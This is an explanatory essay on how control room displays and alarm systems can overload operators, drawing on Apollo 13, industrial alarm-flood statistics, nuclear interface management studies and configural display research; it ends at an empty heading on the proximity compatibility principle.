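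The controller later noticed that the tank had lost its pressure. By then he had seen other signs of trouble, and the reading was one of many abnormal ones in his systems. Most of his colleagues were also seeing problems in theirs. The team pursued several hypotheses and took 54 minutes to realise that the command module was failing and that an explosion in the oxygen system had caused all these problems.

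Murray and Cox think that anyone who had seen the pressure climb past its limit and then plunge could have deduced the explosion with a comparatively small leap. They wrote this knowing the answer, so they may have underestimated the leap. Still, the sequence of readings gives more evidence than the last one alone. A reading of 19 pounds per square inch could mean a broken sensor, a slow leak or a burst tank. A fall of 989 pounds per square inch in three seconds rules out the slow leak, and the rise just before it makes a burst more likely. A plot of the last ten minutes would have kept that evidence on the screen for anyone who looked late, though we can't know how many of the 54 minutes it would have saved.

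For two weeks after the accident, the controller had a recurring nightmare in which he looked at the screen and saw only meaningless numbers. In the final version, he saw the pressure rise and then drop, and told the flight director exactly what had happened.

### Three criteria for a better representation

After the Apollo case, *Behind Human Error* sets out three connected criteria for displays, which come from Woods's own work:

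1. Put data into context, by showing each value with related values and collecting the data that bear on an important question.
2. Highlight change and events, such as a value approaching a limit or moving unusually fast.
3. Highlight contrasts, by showing how the actual course of events departs from an expected or reference course.

A display might give context for the oxygen tank's pressure by showing it next to its limits and the pressure in the other oxygen tank. A trace of the pressure over time would show the change. The designer could show the contrast by drawing the expected pressure behind the trace.

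Turning the number red would not meet the last criterion. Woods and colleagues observe that a red number shows that a value is abnormal but not what it should be. A red 19 looks the same whether the pressure should be 25 or 900, and a controller who doesn't remember the correct value has to look it up.

Designers who apply these criteria still have to decide which changes are interesting. According to the book, this takes active effort because default displays show individual values. Woods already knew which tank had exploded when he drew his graphic overview of the Apollo data. Still, a designer can plot tank pressure over time without anticipating an explosion.

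### Three explanations for data overload

Woods and colleagues compare three explanations in their study of data overload. One is clutter, which here would mean that 54 changing numbers were simply too many.

In the early 1980s, designers who saw the problem as clutter tried to work out how much data a person can take in at once. Some guidelines limited how much of a screen could be lit, and one put the optimum at 18 percent of the pixels. Woods and colleagues think this is the wrong measure. They quote the psychologist Max Wertheimer, who said, looking out of a window, that in theory he might count 327 shades of brightness and colour, but he saw a house, trees and sky. People see objects rather than points of light, so extra marks can make a display less cluttered if they organise what is there. For example, a thin box around each tank's readings adds lit pixels but makes the page easier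 to scan. Removing data often just moves them to another screen, which the operator then has to find.

An intelligence analyst with thousands of reports and one afternoon to read them faces what Woods and colleagues call a workload bottleneck, a shortage of time. The usual remedies are search tools and software that ranks items or notifies people about them. Woods and colleagues consider these tools necessary but not sufficient. They point out that aircraft designers had earlier automated cockpit work for similar reasons, and pilots ended up with new things to monitor and coordinate.

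Apollo 13 best fits the explanation that people struggle to find the significance of data when nobody knows in advance what will matter. The quantity alone is hard to blame, because anyone can read 54 numbers in a minute or so. Two of those numbers mattered enormously for a few seconds, but the display made them look like the other 52.

### The same datum in different contexts

A message's importance is hard to establish in advance because it depends on context. Woods and colleagues take the example of "valve X is closed", which can call for anything from no response to immediate action. By itself, the message gives only the state of a component. If the valve should be open in the current mode of operation, the message shows that someone or something has set it wrongly. If the valve is on the only path filling a tank, the tank has lost its supply. If another path can fill the tank, or nobody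 needs the tank at the moment, the operator can safely leave the valve for later.

What an alarm means depends partly on what the operator is thinking. During normal running, it shows that something has gone wrong. In the middle of a diagnosis, the same alarm may support one explanation or suggest a new one. If the crew has settled on a diagnosis and is carrying out a repair, the alarm may be a sign that the diagnosis was wrong, because the plant isn't responding as it should.

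During the Apollo 11 landing in 1969, an astronaut reported that the lunar module's computer was showing alarm code 1202, and the first replies from mission control included "What's a 1202?" Memorizing the codes would not have been enough, because the same code could indicate either a trivial fault or a reason to abandon the landing. Shortly before the mission, flight controllers had discovered that the computer could produce such alarms and had written simple rules for responding to them. They could ignore certain alarms that occurred only once, or that kept recurring while the other indicators were fine. Some other alarms required abandoning the landing immediately, even if they occurred only once.

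### Why filters only partly work

A filter removes data that seem unimportant, and a fixed priority ranks data by importance. Both depend on someone judging importance beforehand, for a typical situation. Woods and colleagues mention a nuclear accident scenario that is difficult for crews because the critical piece of data is usually unimportant. A filter designed around normal operation would probably hide it.

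Later events can also change the importance of information that has already been filtered. During Zaire's civil war in 1997, Laurent Kabila unexpectedly emerged as the leader of the rebels. Old reports about his ties to leaders in Uganda and Rwanda, which had been of minor interest, suddenly helped explain the war. An analyst whose software had discarded those reports would have had to start again.

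The rules for Apollo 11 show the strengths and limits of a good filter. They took into account how often an alarm occurred and what the other indicators showed, and they were quick enough to use during a landing. But they covered only alarms and combinations that the controllers had anticipated. Woods and colleagues call reducing the data a "finesse" because it makes the problem more manageable without dealing with what makes it hard.

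They prefer displays that make selected data stand out while leaving the rest visible, so that an operator who has focused on the wrong thing can recover. They judge a set of displays by whether it helps people notice things they weren't looking for.

They go further and describe the clutter approach as "utterly incapable" of dealing with context. That is a fair warning against deleting data that seem unimportant, but it would be too harsh a judgment of filtering in general, because much of what reaches operators is repetition. One petrochemical plant had an alarm that went off 921 times in seven days, and the operators probably didn't need all 921 in any context.

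### Alarm floods

An alarm is supposed to indicate a problem that needs a response from the operator. Usually, each measurement has a limit, and crossing it sets off a sound and a flashing message. This works well for single faults with few consequences. But if a large pump stops, the flow falls, the pressure drops downstream, a level rises upstream and something overheats, and each of these has its own alarm. Even if every alarm is correct, the operator gets dozens of messages about one event, often with the cause and its effects at the same priority, when there is already a lot to do.

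After lightning struck Apollo 12 in 1969, a controller said that "the whole place just lit up" and that the lights did not help show what had gone wrong. The crew at Three Mile Island had much the same complaint ten years later. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton cites an estimate that a major incident in a nuclear power station may produce between 50 and 300 alarms a minute, which at the upper end leaves an operator a fifth of a second for each.

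Floods can also last a long time. *Alarm handling*, a briefing note from the oil and gas industry group HPOG, cites figures for the Longford gas plant in Australia from a book by Andrew Hopkins. Operators there had 300 to 400 alarms a day, but during one incident they had 8,500, at about twelve a minute. At that rate, 8,500 alarms would take nearly twelve hours.

Staff at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the July 1994 explosion, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?* from HSE, the British safety regulator. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* adds that the control panel graphics gave no overview of the process, and that a valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. These shortcomings may well have made one another worse. Operators can sometimes ignore the alarm list for a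 while if they have a good overview, but without one they have little else to go on.

### Nuisance alarms

Operators also have to deal with alarms that need no response. A chattering alarm switches on and off repeatedly, often because a measurement is hovering around its limit. If an alarm sounds when a tank is 80 percent full and clears at 79.9, ripples on the surface can set it off again and again. Engineers can add a deadband, so that the alarm clears only when the level drops further, such as to 77 percent. They can also add a delay, so that the alarm sounds only if the level stays above the limit for a set time. A stale alarm stays on for a day or more, and people stop noticing it.

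Even a fairly accurate alarm can be a nuisance if the event it detects is rare. Suppose a leak happens on one shift in 1,000, and an alarm detects 99 percent of leaks but also goes off on 1 percent of the shifts without one. Over 100,000 shifts, the alarm will catch 99 of the 100 leaks and go off falsely on 999 of the 99,900 shifts without a leak. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, about 9 percent, will be genuine, so an operator who distrusts the alarm will usually be right.

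Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the alarm would miss more leaks. Another option is to give the alarm more than two states. In 1988 Robert Sorkin and colleagues proposed likelihood alarms, which indicate whether a failure is possible, probable or certain. Sarter says that under high workload these are better than ordinary alarms at helping operators decide whether and when to interrupt their current task.

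She also describes a driving simulator experiment by John Lee and colleagues, in which collision warnings grew stronger as the danger increased. Drivers kept a greater safety margin with the graded warnings, trusted them more and made fewer inappropriate responses to nuisance alarms. The graded version gave more warnings in total, but there was no sign that drivers found it more annoying. Drivers watch only one road, though, so the result may not hold for someone receiving graded warnings from 500 sensors.

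### How many alarms an operator can handle

EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of engineering equipment users, and the American standard ISA-18.2 set most of the industrial targets. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines figures from the third edition of the guide and the 2016 version of the standard. Its figures are for one operator console in a large plant with a central control room. The guide has since reached its fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024).

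| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes, plant stable | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | over 2.5% |
| Stale alarms | under 5 (ISA) or under 10 (EEMUA) | more than 20 |

An alarm flood begins when the rate exceeds ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when it falls below five in ten minutes. One percent of a 30-day month is a little over seven hours, so even a console that just misses the 1% target could have a seven-hour flood every month.

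The average alarm rate has to be read alongside the other measures because it can hide a flood. One alarm every ten minutes makes 144 a day. A console that is silent for 22 hours and produces 144 alarms in the other two has the same average, but its operator has to deal with twelve alarms every ten minutes during those two hours.

The limit of ten alarms in ten minutes has some research behind it. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) describes an earlier study that used videos of operators handling upsets in realistic simulators. The researchers estimated that responding to an alarm takes about 49 seconds, based on how often the operators did various tasks and how long these took. If operators should be busy no more than 80 percent of the time, each alarm needs about 61 seconds (49 / 0.8), which allows roughly ten alarms in ten minutes.

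This is an average and covers only the response. The IChemE guidance allows an operator ten minutes to evaluate a problem, correct it and see the measurement recover, so the target for normal running is much lower. With ten alarms in ten minutes, an operator has hardly any time to check whether a correction worked.

Reising and Montgomery compared these targets with records from 37 consoles at refineries and petrochemical plants, mostly in North America. About a third of the consoles averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes, and about a quarter averaged between one and two. The mean across all consoles was 2.3, compared with roughly five in an earlier British survey. Peak rates were much worse, with only two consoles never exceeding 20 alarms in ten minutes and 24 exceeding 100 at least once.

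The records date from around 2001 to 2003, and the companies admitted that their better consoles were over-represented, so the typical plant of that time was probably worse. The two consoles with low peaks may simply have had a quiet month, because the study did not record when upsets occurred. Still, the study suggests that a plant can have acceptable alarm rates on an ordinary day and overwhelm its operators with alarms during an emergency.

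### What redesign achieves

The usual remedy is alarm rationalisation, in which a team reviews the purpose of each alarm and removes or changes those that aren't justified. HSE says that every alarm should have a defined response, and that operators should have enough time to carry it out before the situation gets worse. The IChemE guidance suggests a distribution of about 80 percent low, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high priority, because a high priority doesn't help operators choose between alarms if half of them have it.

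Teams often begin with the alarms that go off most. The petrochemical plant with the 921 repetitions averaged one alarm a minute, and nine alarms accounted for 85 percent of all alarm activity. Another thirty were standing alarms, which stayed on the display more or less permanently. HPOG reports that the company removed 25 percent of its alarms and changed another 15 percent. The average alarm rate fell by 26 percent, and the number of standing alarms dropped to eight.

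The reduction in standing alarms is substantial. The lower alarm rate is less impressive, because it is still more than seven alarms every ten minutes. On EEMUA's scale, as Reising and Montgomery give it, a rate of five to ten is likely to be over-demanding. Nine alarms produced 85 percent of the activity, so one might have hoped for a larger drop in the rate.

Reising and Montgomery looked for what distinguished the better consoles, but found no single factor strongly related to the average alarm rate. They then tested combinations of fourteen factors, including the number of control valves, the proportion of alarms the company had reviewed, and how often staff checked the most troublesome alarms. The model they chose accounted for a little over half of the variation in the rate. That figure is probably too high, because they picked the best combination using only about forty sets of data.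 They concluded that there was no "silver bullet" and recommended continuous measurement and improvement.

To reduce floods of alarms, plants may need alarms that change with the state of the process. When the crew switches off a pump, for example, software can suppress the low-flow alarm that would otherwise stay on. This removes many useless messages, but if the software registers a running pump as off, it may suppress an alarm that the crew needs.

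Alarm counts are easy to collect, but they don't measure whether operators notice the right event. A company could meet every target in the table by deleting alarms that rarely matter, even if one of them is the only clue to a rare fault. To find out whether a redesign has helped, someone also has to put a crew in a simulator, introduce a fault they don't expect, and measure how long they take to find it.

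## The extra tasks of finding and managing displays

After an alarm, the operator has to find out what happened, and the data that would explain it are often on a screen that isn't open. With fixed instruments, the operator could walk over to the right panel, but on a computer they have to remember that a display exists, open it, find the right item and later close it. These steps take attention that the operator may need for running the plant.

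### The keyhole effect

A computerised control room may have thousands of display pages. If it has 2,000 and an operator has six screens showing one page each, the operator can see only 0.3 percent of the pages at once. This very limited view of the available data is called the keyhole effect.

John O'Hara and colleagues studied its consequences for the US nuclear regulator in NRC's *The Effects of Interface Management Tasks On Crew Performance and Safety*, published in 2002. In older control rooms, they note, operators "walked the boards". Every alarm, gauge and switch had its own place and stayed there. Operators of computerised rooms mostly sit at a console and bring the plant to them, one page after another. The researchers use the term interface management tasks for work that operators do on the display itself rather than on the plant. They distinguish five kinds:

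- configuring a workstation, such as choosing what its programmable keys do
- navigating to a particular display or control
- arranging windows, or the items within one
- interrogating the interface, for example to find out where the current page belongs or how recent a file is
- automating, which means setting up shortcuts for the other work

Software makes it easy to add pages, so they accumulate. *Behind Human Error* notes that manufacturers also have a commercial reason to add features, because they can sell the same device to operating rooms, intensive care units and nursing homes if it includes everything that any of them needs. A physician in the operating room then has to navigate past the menus meant for nursing homes.

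### Following up a purple number

*Behind Human Error* describes, as an example, a computer workstation for diagnosing faults. It has one screen, divided into several windows, and shows most readings as numbers. Its artificial intelligence software can test components and diagnose them. A reading is white when normal, red while the software is testing the component, and purple once the software has diagnosed something abnormal.

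Suppose the outlet pressure of a cooling pump turns purple. An operator who notices has to do roughly the following:

1. Decide whether the change matters now. The colour doesn't show why the software considers the reading important. The change may be expected, or something else may be more urgent.
2. Think of other data that would help explain it, such as the flow through the pump, the current its motor draws and the level in the tank that feeds it.
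3. Recall where those readings are. By default, each one has a single home somewhere in the system, so they may be on three different pages.
4. Open the pages, possibly through several layers of menus.
5. Get oriented on each new page and search it for the right item, while remembering the numbers from the previous ones.
6. Close the windows that are no longer needed.

The last step, tidying the screen, is easy to put off. But a window left open may cover a reading that is about to change, and the operator may not realise it should be closed until a new event needs attention.

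Deciding whether the pressure matters and what else to check is diagnosis, which an operator would have to do with any instruments. Recalling, opening, searching and tidying displays has nothing to do with the pump. The paper describes it as ironic that a workstation with advanced graphics and intelligent software should add such work. The software presumably used some other readings to reach its diagnosis, so a designer could have had it show those readings together.

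Some comparisons require the operator to switch back and forth between pages, which researchers call display thrashing. An operator who needs to see each of two pages once a minute makes 120 switches an hour. If each switch takes five seconds, the operator spends ten minutes of every hour changing pages.

This example analyzes what a design demands and does not measure how people performed with it. An operator who used the workstation every day would learn where the common readings are and find them quickly, but would still have to search for the uncommon ones.

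### Clumsy automation

During normal operation, an operator can leave the same few pages open all shift and hardly touch the keyboard. During a fault, readings change in several parts of the plant, and the operator has to consider more explanations and talk to more people. The operator therefore needs more pages that are not already open, and has less time to find them.

Earl Wiener, who studied automation in airline cockpits, used the term "clumsy automation" for a device of this sort, which saves work when there is little to do and adds work when there is a lot. Sarter and Woods found this pattern in pilots' use of flight management computers, which can fly an aircraft along a route the pilots have typed in. Entering a route takes many keystrokes, often on several pages, which is no great burden in a quiet phase of flight. Near a busy airport, however, air traffic controllers keep changing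 their instructions, and each change may mean more typing. Pilots tended to switch to more direct ways of controlling the aircraft at such times, and they called this "escaping" from the computer.

A device can reduce average workload and still overload its user at the busiest time. Suppose it saves an anaesthetist two minutes of work in each of five quiet hours but adds three minutes during the busiest ten minutes of the operation. It saves seven minutes overall, but an anaesthetist who already had eight minutes of work to do in those ten minutes now has eleven.

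Routine tests can miss the work of finding and managing displays. *Behind Human Error* observes that designers often build new technology around textbook scenarios, in which a standard response deals with a single fault. The data for such a fault are probably on a page that is already open or that the procedure names. The book recommends adding complications, such as a second failure or incomplete instructions. Usability tests that ask people to open the page for pump 3 are also weak because they measure how fast people find a page after being told which one they need. During a real fault, working out which page they need may be the hardest part.

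### A new monitor in the operating room

Cook and Woods (1996), in *Adapting to new technology in the operating room*, studied what happened when a hospital introduced a new computer system for monitoring patients during heart surgery. They followed, step by step, how physicians used the computer in 22 procedures. In most of these, a bypass machine did the work of the patient's heart and lungs for part of the operation.

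The anaesthetists had previously used a set of separate devices, each with its own sensor and display. The new system brought all the measurements together on one screen, with several windows and a large set of menus. Physicians could choose how to see the data, but they had to learn how to do it. Related measurements had been visible together before, but now physicians often had to call them up one at a time. Someone also occasionally had to clear away windows to keep them from covering a measurement worth watching. Cook and Woods report that the new physical and mental burdens "tended to congregate at times of high demand".

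The physicians dealt with this partly by changing the device, a practice the researchers call system tailoring. They set up the screen so that each measurement had a fixed place, and left it that way. In effect, they recreated the old row of separate instruments and gave up much of the flexibility that was meant to be the new system's advantage.

The physicians also changed their own habits, which is called task tailoring. They did what they could on the computer during quiet periods so they wouldn't need it during busy ones. They learned when to tidy the screen, and they stuck to a few familiar paths through the menus to avoid getting lost. The researchers sampled the physicians' use of the system over its first three months and found that they had used only some of the available options.

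Unfamiliarity could explain these problems, since those were the first months with a new machine. *Behind Human Error* disputes this explanation, arguing that complaints may later die down because people have arranged their work around the device's faults, even though the faults remain. Both explanations could be true, and observing the introduction of one system can't separate them. Nor can it show whether patients fared better or worse than with the old devices.

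Woods and colleagues call an adaptation brittle if it works in ordinary conditions and fails in unusual ones. Doing the computer work early is brittle because it depends on knowing in advance what the screen will have to show, and a surprising complication may call for a different arrangement at a critical moment. Sticking to familiar menu paths is also brittle, because a physician who needs a rarely used measurement has to reach it by a path nobody has practised. The fixed layout seems less brittle because it removes work rather than moving it to another time, but it helps only while the screen shows the measurements that matter.

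Adaptations also hide the problem from the people who could fix it. A designer who visits the operating room sees a device that seems to work smoothly. *Behind Human Error* describes an examination of all the incidents in one medical service over six months. Some of them involved clumsy computer systems, but the institution's own reviews rarely considered the design of those systems. They focused on the individuals involved and on how staff should work around the difficulties.

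The book suggests looking for paper notes that people have stuck on or near a device, which are a good sign that it requires them to remember too much. *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance*, a paper on new computer technology in heart surgery, goes further and treats tailoring as a research tool. How people alter a device may show how they actually combine data and make decisions, and designers could use this information for the next version.

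### Interface management in nuclear control rooms

The NRC's researchers started from the idea that a task can go badly because the operator has too little attention or too little data. Interface management can cause either problem. An operator who puts effort into finding pages has less attention left for the plant, which the researchers call a resource-limited effect. If the operator concentrates on the plant and leaves the pages closed, important data stay hidden, which they call a data-limited effect.

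To see whether this happens in practice, O'Hara and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed experts from many industries, walked through scenarios at seven process control facilities and drew on two simulator studies. They found evidence of both effects, although very few studies had examined the question directly in complex work. Operators gave interface management a low priority and frequently skipped it, often preferring to use whatever displays were already open even if better ones were available.

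Operators were also reluctant to look for displays when they weren't busy, so workload is only part of the explanation. Some did not know where the information was or how to set up a display, and many said their training in this was poor or missing. An operator who is mistaken about what is wrong with the plant may also decide that a page isn't worth opening, even though it might correct the mistake.

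Poor organisation of the pages adds to the work of finding and managing them. Designers usually group displays by plant system, with one set for the feedwater and another for the turbine, but routine jobs tend to involve several systems. The NRC researchers recommend adding displays organised by task, such as one that follows the steps of an emergency procedure. They would keep the system displays for diagnosing faults and handling unplanned situations. Designers could also put more information on each page. Operators in one study found denser pages crowded at first but came to like them with experience, which is a further reason to doubt the old rules about how much of a screen to fill.

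It is harder to establish whether any of this endangers a plant. The NRC's researchers gave a team of specialists a description of an imaginary conventional control room converted to computer displays, computerised procedures and on-screen controls. The specialists concluded that the change was "likely to be potentially safety significant". Among other things, they thought it could make accidents more probable and their consequences worse. But under the rules, a single "likely" among the answers to seven questions was enough for that verdict, and the specialists had been told beforehand what kinds of human performance problems computer-based systems can cause. The researchers say the result means that regulators should check such conversions for these problems, not that the conversions are unsafe.

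*Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 59 official event reports from Chinese nuclear plants between 2021 and 2025. About 43 percent of the events involved an interface deficiency. In those events, the odds that someone had departed from a procedure were 2.35 times as high as in the others.

An odds ratio of 2.35 can mean that the probability less than doubled. If staff had departed from a procedure in 40 percent of the events without an interface problem, the odds would be 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 2.35 gives odds of 1.57, which is a probability of 61 percent, about one and a half times as high.

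The study also covers interface deficiencies in general, including misleading labels, bad layouts and screens that don't match the written procedure, so it can't show how much trouble came from searching for pages. Because it contains only events serious enough to report, it leaves out the shifts on which crews coped with the same screens. Xiao and colleagues think it undercounts interface problems for this reason. It probably does, but the missing shifts also make it impossible to say how often a poor interface leads to trouble.

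*ATIM* (2026) presents a model that predicts how long operators in digital control rooms take to carry out an action. It uses ACT-R, a general computer simulation of human thinking. In the model, a task's difficulty depends on more than how much there is to do. Easy tasks have a target that stands out. Moderately difficult ones have several items with similar meanings competing for attention, and the hardest combine an inconspicuous target with a long distance for the cursor to travel. Scattered controls can slow down even experienced operators. Adding screens to solve the keyhole problem can therefore slow operators down, because fewer pages are hidden but the cursor has farther to travel. How long an action takes is separate from whether the operator thinks to do it.

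### Visual momentum

Designers can reduce the number of moves between views and make each move easier. Woods introduced the term visual momentum in 1984 for the second aim. *Visual Momentum Redux* (Bennett and Flach, 2012) defines it as the extent to which an interface supports people as they move between the information-seeking activities their work requires. An operator who opens a new page knows at once how it relates to the other pages and where to look if visual momentum is high, but has to work this out if it is low.

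Several techniques help between pages:

- An overview stays visible and shows the state of the whole plant, with the current page marked on it.
- Landmarks are features that look the same wherever they appear, such as a large tank that every page of the cooling system shows in the same corner.
- With overlap, neighbouring pages share some content. If a pipe runs off the right edge of one page, the next page starts with the last pump on that pipe.
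- A consistent format puts the same kind of reading in the same place on every page.
- A map-like arrangement lets the operator go "downstream" to the next page instead of remembering its number.

Bennett and Flach also apply the idea to smaller moves, between the displays on one screen and between the parts of a single display. For example, selecting a pump in a diagram could highlight its line on a nearby graph. Within the graph, a label at the end of each line means the operator doesn't have to look at a separate key.

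The NRC study recommends landmarks too, along with links between related displays and a list of recently opened pages. It also suggests an icon that appears with an alarm and opens the display for the affected equipment at the operator's request. The operator following up the purple number could then open the pump's page without recalling where it is or working through the menus. The landmarks would shorten the search once the page was open.

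Links and lists of recent pages would not help operators much with deciding what else to check, because links lead only where a designer thought someone might want to go and the lists include only pages the operator has already viewed. An overview can help more because it may show an unexpected change in a part of the plant that the operator had no reason to look at.

Bennett and Flach reviewed experiments and successful applications of visual momentum, and believe that designers may underrate its potential. Ten years earlier, the NRC's researchers had looked for evidence on interface management and found few studies comparing designs, except on a few topics such as menus. The reasoning behind the techniques is convincing, but a designer choosing between, say, a better overview and another screen would want to test both with the crew.

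### Screens that operators arrange themselves

If nobody can predict which data will matter, it seems sensible to let operators build their own displays. An operator who suspects a leaking valve could place the temperature of a drain pipe next to the level in a tank, a combination no designer would have thought to provide. People also need different information. At Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, control room operators look after the whole accelerator complex, while specialists called in to repair one machine need far more detail about it.

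Given this freedom, the anaesthetists froze their screens into a fixed arrangement, and the NRC researchers saw operators in other industries do the same. In control rooms with both old instruments and new computer displays, operators often chose the old instruments when things got difficult. The researchers think this is because people can scan a fixed panel and recognise patterns on it with very little effort. When displays move around, operators have to read and think, and they may mistake one display for another and operate the wrong equipment.

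But an operator who arranges a screen once, at the start of a shift, has still used its flexibility, and the result may suit the work better than the manufacturer's layout. The evidence counts mainly against expecting people to redesign their screens during an emergency. Even on that point it is inconclusive, because many of these operators had little training in arranging displays. A fairer test would be to train crews properly, give some a fixed layout and others one they could change, and then give them all a fault that neither layout was designed for.

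*A Dynamic Take on Window Management* (2025) argues for another option, programs that place and resize windows automatically. With ordinary overlapping windows, users have to keep scanning the screen to work out what is where and decide what to move. A program can do this for them by following predefined layouts. The paper evaluates such programs against general design principles and does not test them with control room crews. The risk for a crew is that a window opens by itself and displaces something the operator was using. The NRC's alarm icon avoids this by responding only to requests.

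The NRC's researchers also favour more screens, so that operators can set up the displays they need once and leave them in place. They observe that designers often decide the number of screens before anyone knows what the screens will show. Space and money limit how many screens can be installed, especially in aircraft, but the researchers doubt that, in most control rooms, the savings from fewer screens are worth the extra navigation.

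They advise giving operators enough flexibility to build a new display in unusual circumstances, but not so much that operators must keep rebuilding displays to get ordinary information. Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues (2025), in *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System*, take a similar approach to Fermilab's new controls, designing for the control room operators first. Engineers and physicists can have configurable displays and special tools, provided these don't interfere with the operators' main tasks.

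A console that follows this advice might keep an overview and the main trends in fixed places and leave one screen free. The operator can then compare the drain pipe with the tank on the free screen without covering anything else.

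## What the operator can see and what must be worked out

An operator who has the right readings side by side may still have to combine them. For example, no single meter shows that a tank is leaking, so the operator has to subtract the outflow from the inflow and compare the result with the change in the tank's level. A display can spare the operator this work by showing the leak directly.

### One indicator per sensor

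Control room designers traditionally gave every sensor its own dial or number. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, compare this to measuring with a ruler. Someone with a ruler can find the area of any triangle, but only if they know the formula and have time to use it. Replacing the dials with a computer screen changes little if the screen still shows one number per sensor.

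Vicente and Rasmussen ask the reader to imagine tying a shoelace with two robot arms that obey typed commands. The person reads 15 meters instead of watching the shoe. The meters give three coordinates for each lace, each arm and the shoe, but it would be hard even to notice that a lace had snapped. Vicente and Rasmussen admit that they are exaggerating, and some of the difficulty comes from typing the commands rather than reading the meters.

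The alternative is an instrument that directly measures what the person wants to know. A speedometer, for example, saves a driver from dividing distance by time. But such instruments are specialised. A speedometer can't show how far the car has gone, while a driver with a clock and a distance counter could find both speed and distance.

### A tank that fills too slowly

Take a constructed example. Water flows into a tank at 10 litres a second and out at 8, so the tank should gain 2 litres a second. It actually gains 1. An operator who has only numbers can discover this as follows:

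1. Read the two flows and subtract: 10 − 8 = 2.
2. Read the volume of water in the tank, say 4,000 litres, and remember it.
3. Read the volume again a minute later, when it is 4,060.
4. Subtract, and divide by 60 seconds, which gives 1 litre a second.
5. Compare 1 with 2.

Each of these steps is easy, but the operator needs a reason to start and has to remember two figures for a minute while other things are going on. If the flows change during that minute, the result of the first subtraction is out of date.

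A mass-balance graphic turns most of this into something the operator can see. It shows the inflow as a horizontal bar above the tank and the outflow as a bar below it, on the same scale and starting from the same left edge. A line joins the right-hand ends of the bars. When the flows are equal, the line is vertical. With 10 above and 8 below, the top of the line leans to the right, which means that the level should be rising. (DURESS, a simulated plant that researchers use to test displays, has a graphic of this kind.)

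The level is rising in this example, so an operator who glances at the display might think nothing is wrong. If the leak were 3 litres a second, the level would fall while the line still leaned as it does for a filling tank, and the contradiction would be obvious. To make the smaller discrepancy as easy to see, the designer has to show the actual rate in the same form. One way is to add a dashed line from the end of the outflow bar to the point marked 9 on the upper scale, which is the outflow of 8 plus the actual rise of 1. The solid and dashed lines then form a wedge, and the width of its open end shows the missing litre a second.

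The wedge shows that something is wrong but not what it is. At least four faults would produce it:

| Fault | True inflow | True outflow | True gain | Displayed level if both valves are shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tank leaks 1 litre a second | 10 | 8 | 1 | keeps falling |
| The inflow meter reads 1 too high | 9 | 8 | 1 | stays the same |
| The outflow meter reads 1 too low | 10 | 9 | 1 | stays the same |
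| The level sensor registers half of any change | 10 | 8 | 2 | stays the same |

Shutting both valves would separate the leak from the instrument faults, but an operator can't always do that in a running plant.

The graphic also depends on three independent sensors. Suppose the tank has no outflow meter, and the software instead calculates the outflow from the other two readings as 10 − 1 = 9. The solid and dashed lines will then always coincide, however badly the tank leaks.

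### How much effort a picture can save

Software could also do the subtraction and show only the result. Nothelfer and Franconeri, in *Measures of the Benefit of Direct Encoding of Data Deltas*, measured how much this helps. Thirteen students searched for the one pair of values that differed in the opposite direction from all the others, such as a short bar to the left of a tall one among pairs with the tall bar on the left. When the screen showed both values, each additional pair added 164 to 266 milliseconds to the search, depending on whether dashes, bars or sloping lines represented the values. When it showed only the difference, each additional pair added 8 to 135 milliseconds. Going from two pairs to ten added between 1.3 and 2.1 seconds with separate values, but less than a tenth of a second with the best difference display.

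The benefit was smaller in other tasks. Showing the differences improved students' accuracy by 30 percent when they judged at a glance whether increases or decreases were more common among ten pairs, and by 25 percent when they estimated the average difference.

Sloping lines gained less than bars or dashes, which matters for the tank graphic because its main feature is a slope. Nothelfer and Franconeri suspect that neighbouring slopes merge into peaks and valleys, which makes each line hard to see separately. One tank graphic should not have this problem, but a row of ten might.

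A display that shows only differences hides the readings themselves. A difference of 2 could come from flows of 10 and 8 or of 100 and 98, and these may require different actions. The number of possible differences also grows quickly with the number of readings. Eight readings make 28 pairs, and the designer has to guess which of them the operator will need.

### Configural displays and emergent features

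The tank graphic shows the separate flows and the difference between them. It is a configural display, a graphic that combines several variables so that their relation appears as a shape. The slope of the line is an emergent feature, a visual property that arises only when graphical elements are combined, since neither bar has a slope on its own.

The terms separable, integral and configural come from laboratory work by the psychologists Wendell Garner and James Pomerantz, who studied how people perceive simple patterns, often sets of parentheses. They found that some visual properties, such as colour and shape, are separable, meaning that people can attend to one and ignore the other. Others, such as hue and brightness, are integral, meaning that one cannot exist without the other. Configural properties fall between the two. Each can exist alone, but together they produce something new,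 such as symmetry or an angle.

*Proximity Compatibility in Medical Diagnosis Displays* (Haarbauer, 2001) gives the example of a car's speed and travel time. If a display shows them as numbers, the reader has to multiply them to find the distance. A display can instead show them as the width and height of a rectangle whose area represents the distance, so the reader can estimate it without calculating, but only roughly. Earlier experiments cited by Nothelfer and Franconeri found that people compare areas less precisely than lengths. Few people would notice that a rectangle of 16 by 5 has the same area as one of 10 by 8.

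A rectangle used in this way is also an object display, which maps several variables onto the features of a single object. The most tested version is the radial polygon. Its axes, one for each variable, spread from a central point like spokes, and lines connect the current values to form a closed shape. With suitable scaling, a plant running normally appears as a regular polygon, and a fault appears as a dent or a spike. Herman Chernoff's version, used by statisticians, shows the variables as the features of a cartoon face.

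A display doesn't need to form an object to have an emergent feature. Suppose a process's output should be the average of its two inputs, which are 4 and 10. If three evenly spaced bars show the values with the output in the middle, their tops lie on a straight line when the output is 7, as it should be, and an output of 5 makes a visible kink. If the designer moves the output bar to the end, the order becomes 4, 10, 7, and the straight line disappears although the bars are the same.

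### The proximity compatibility principle

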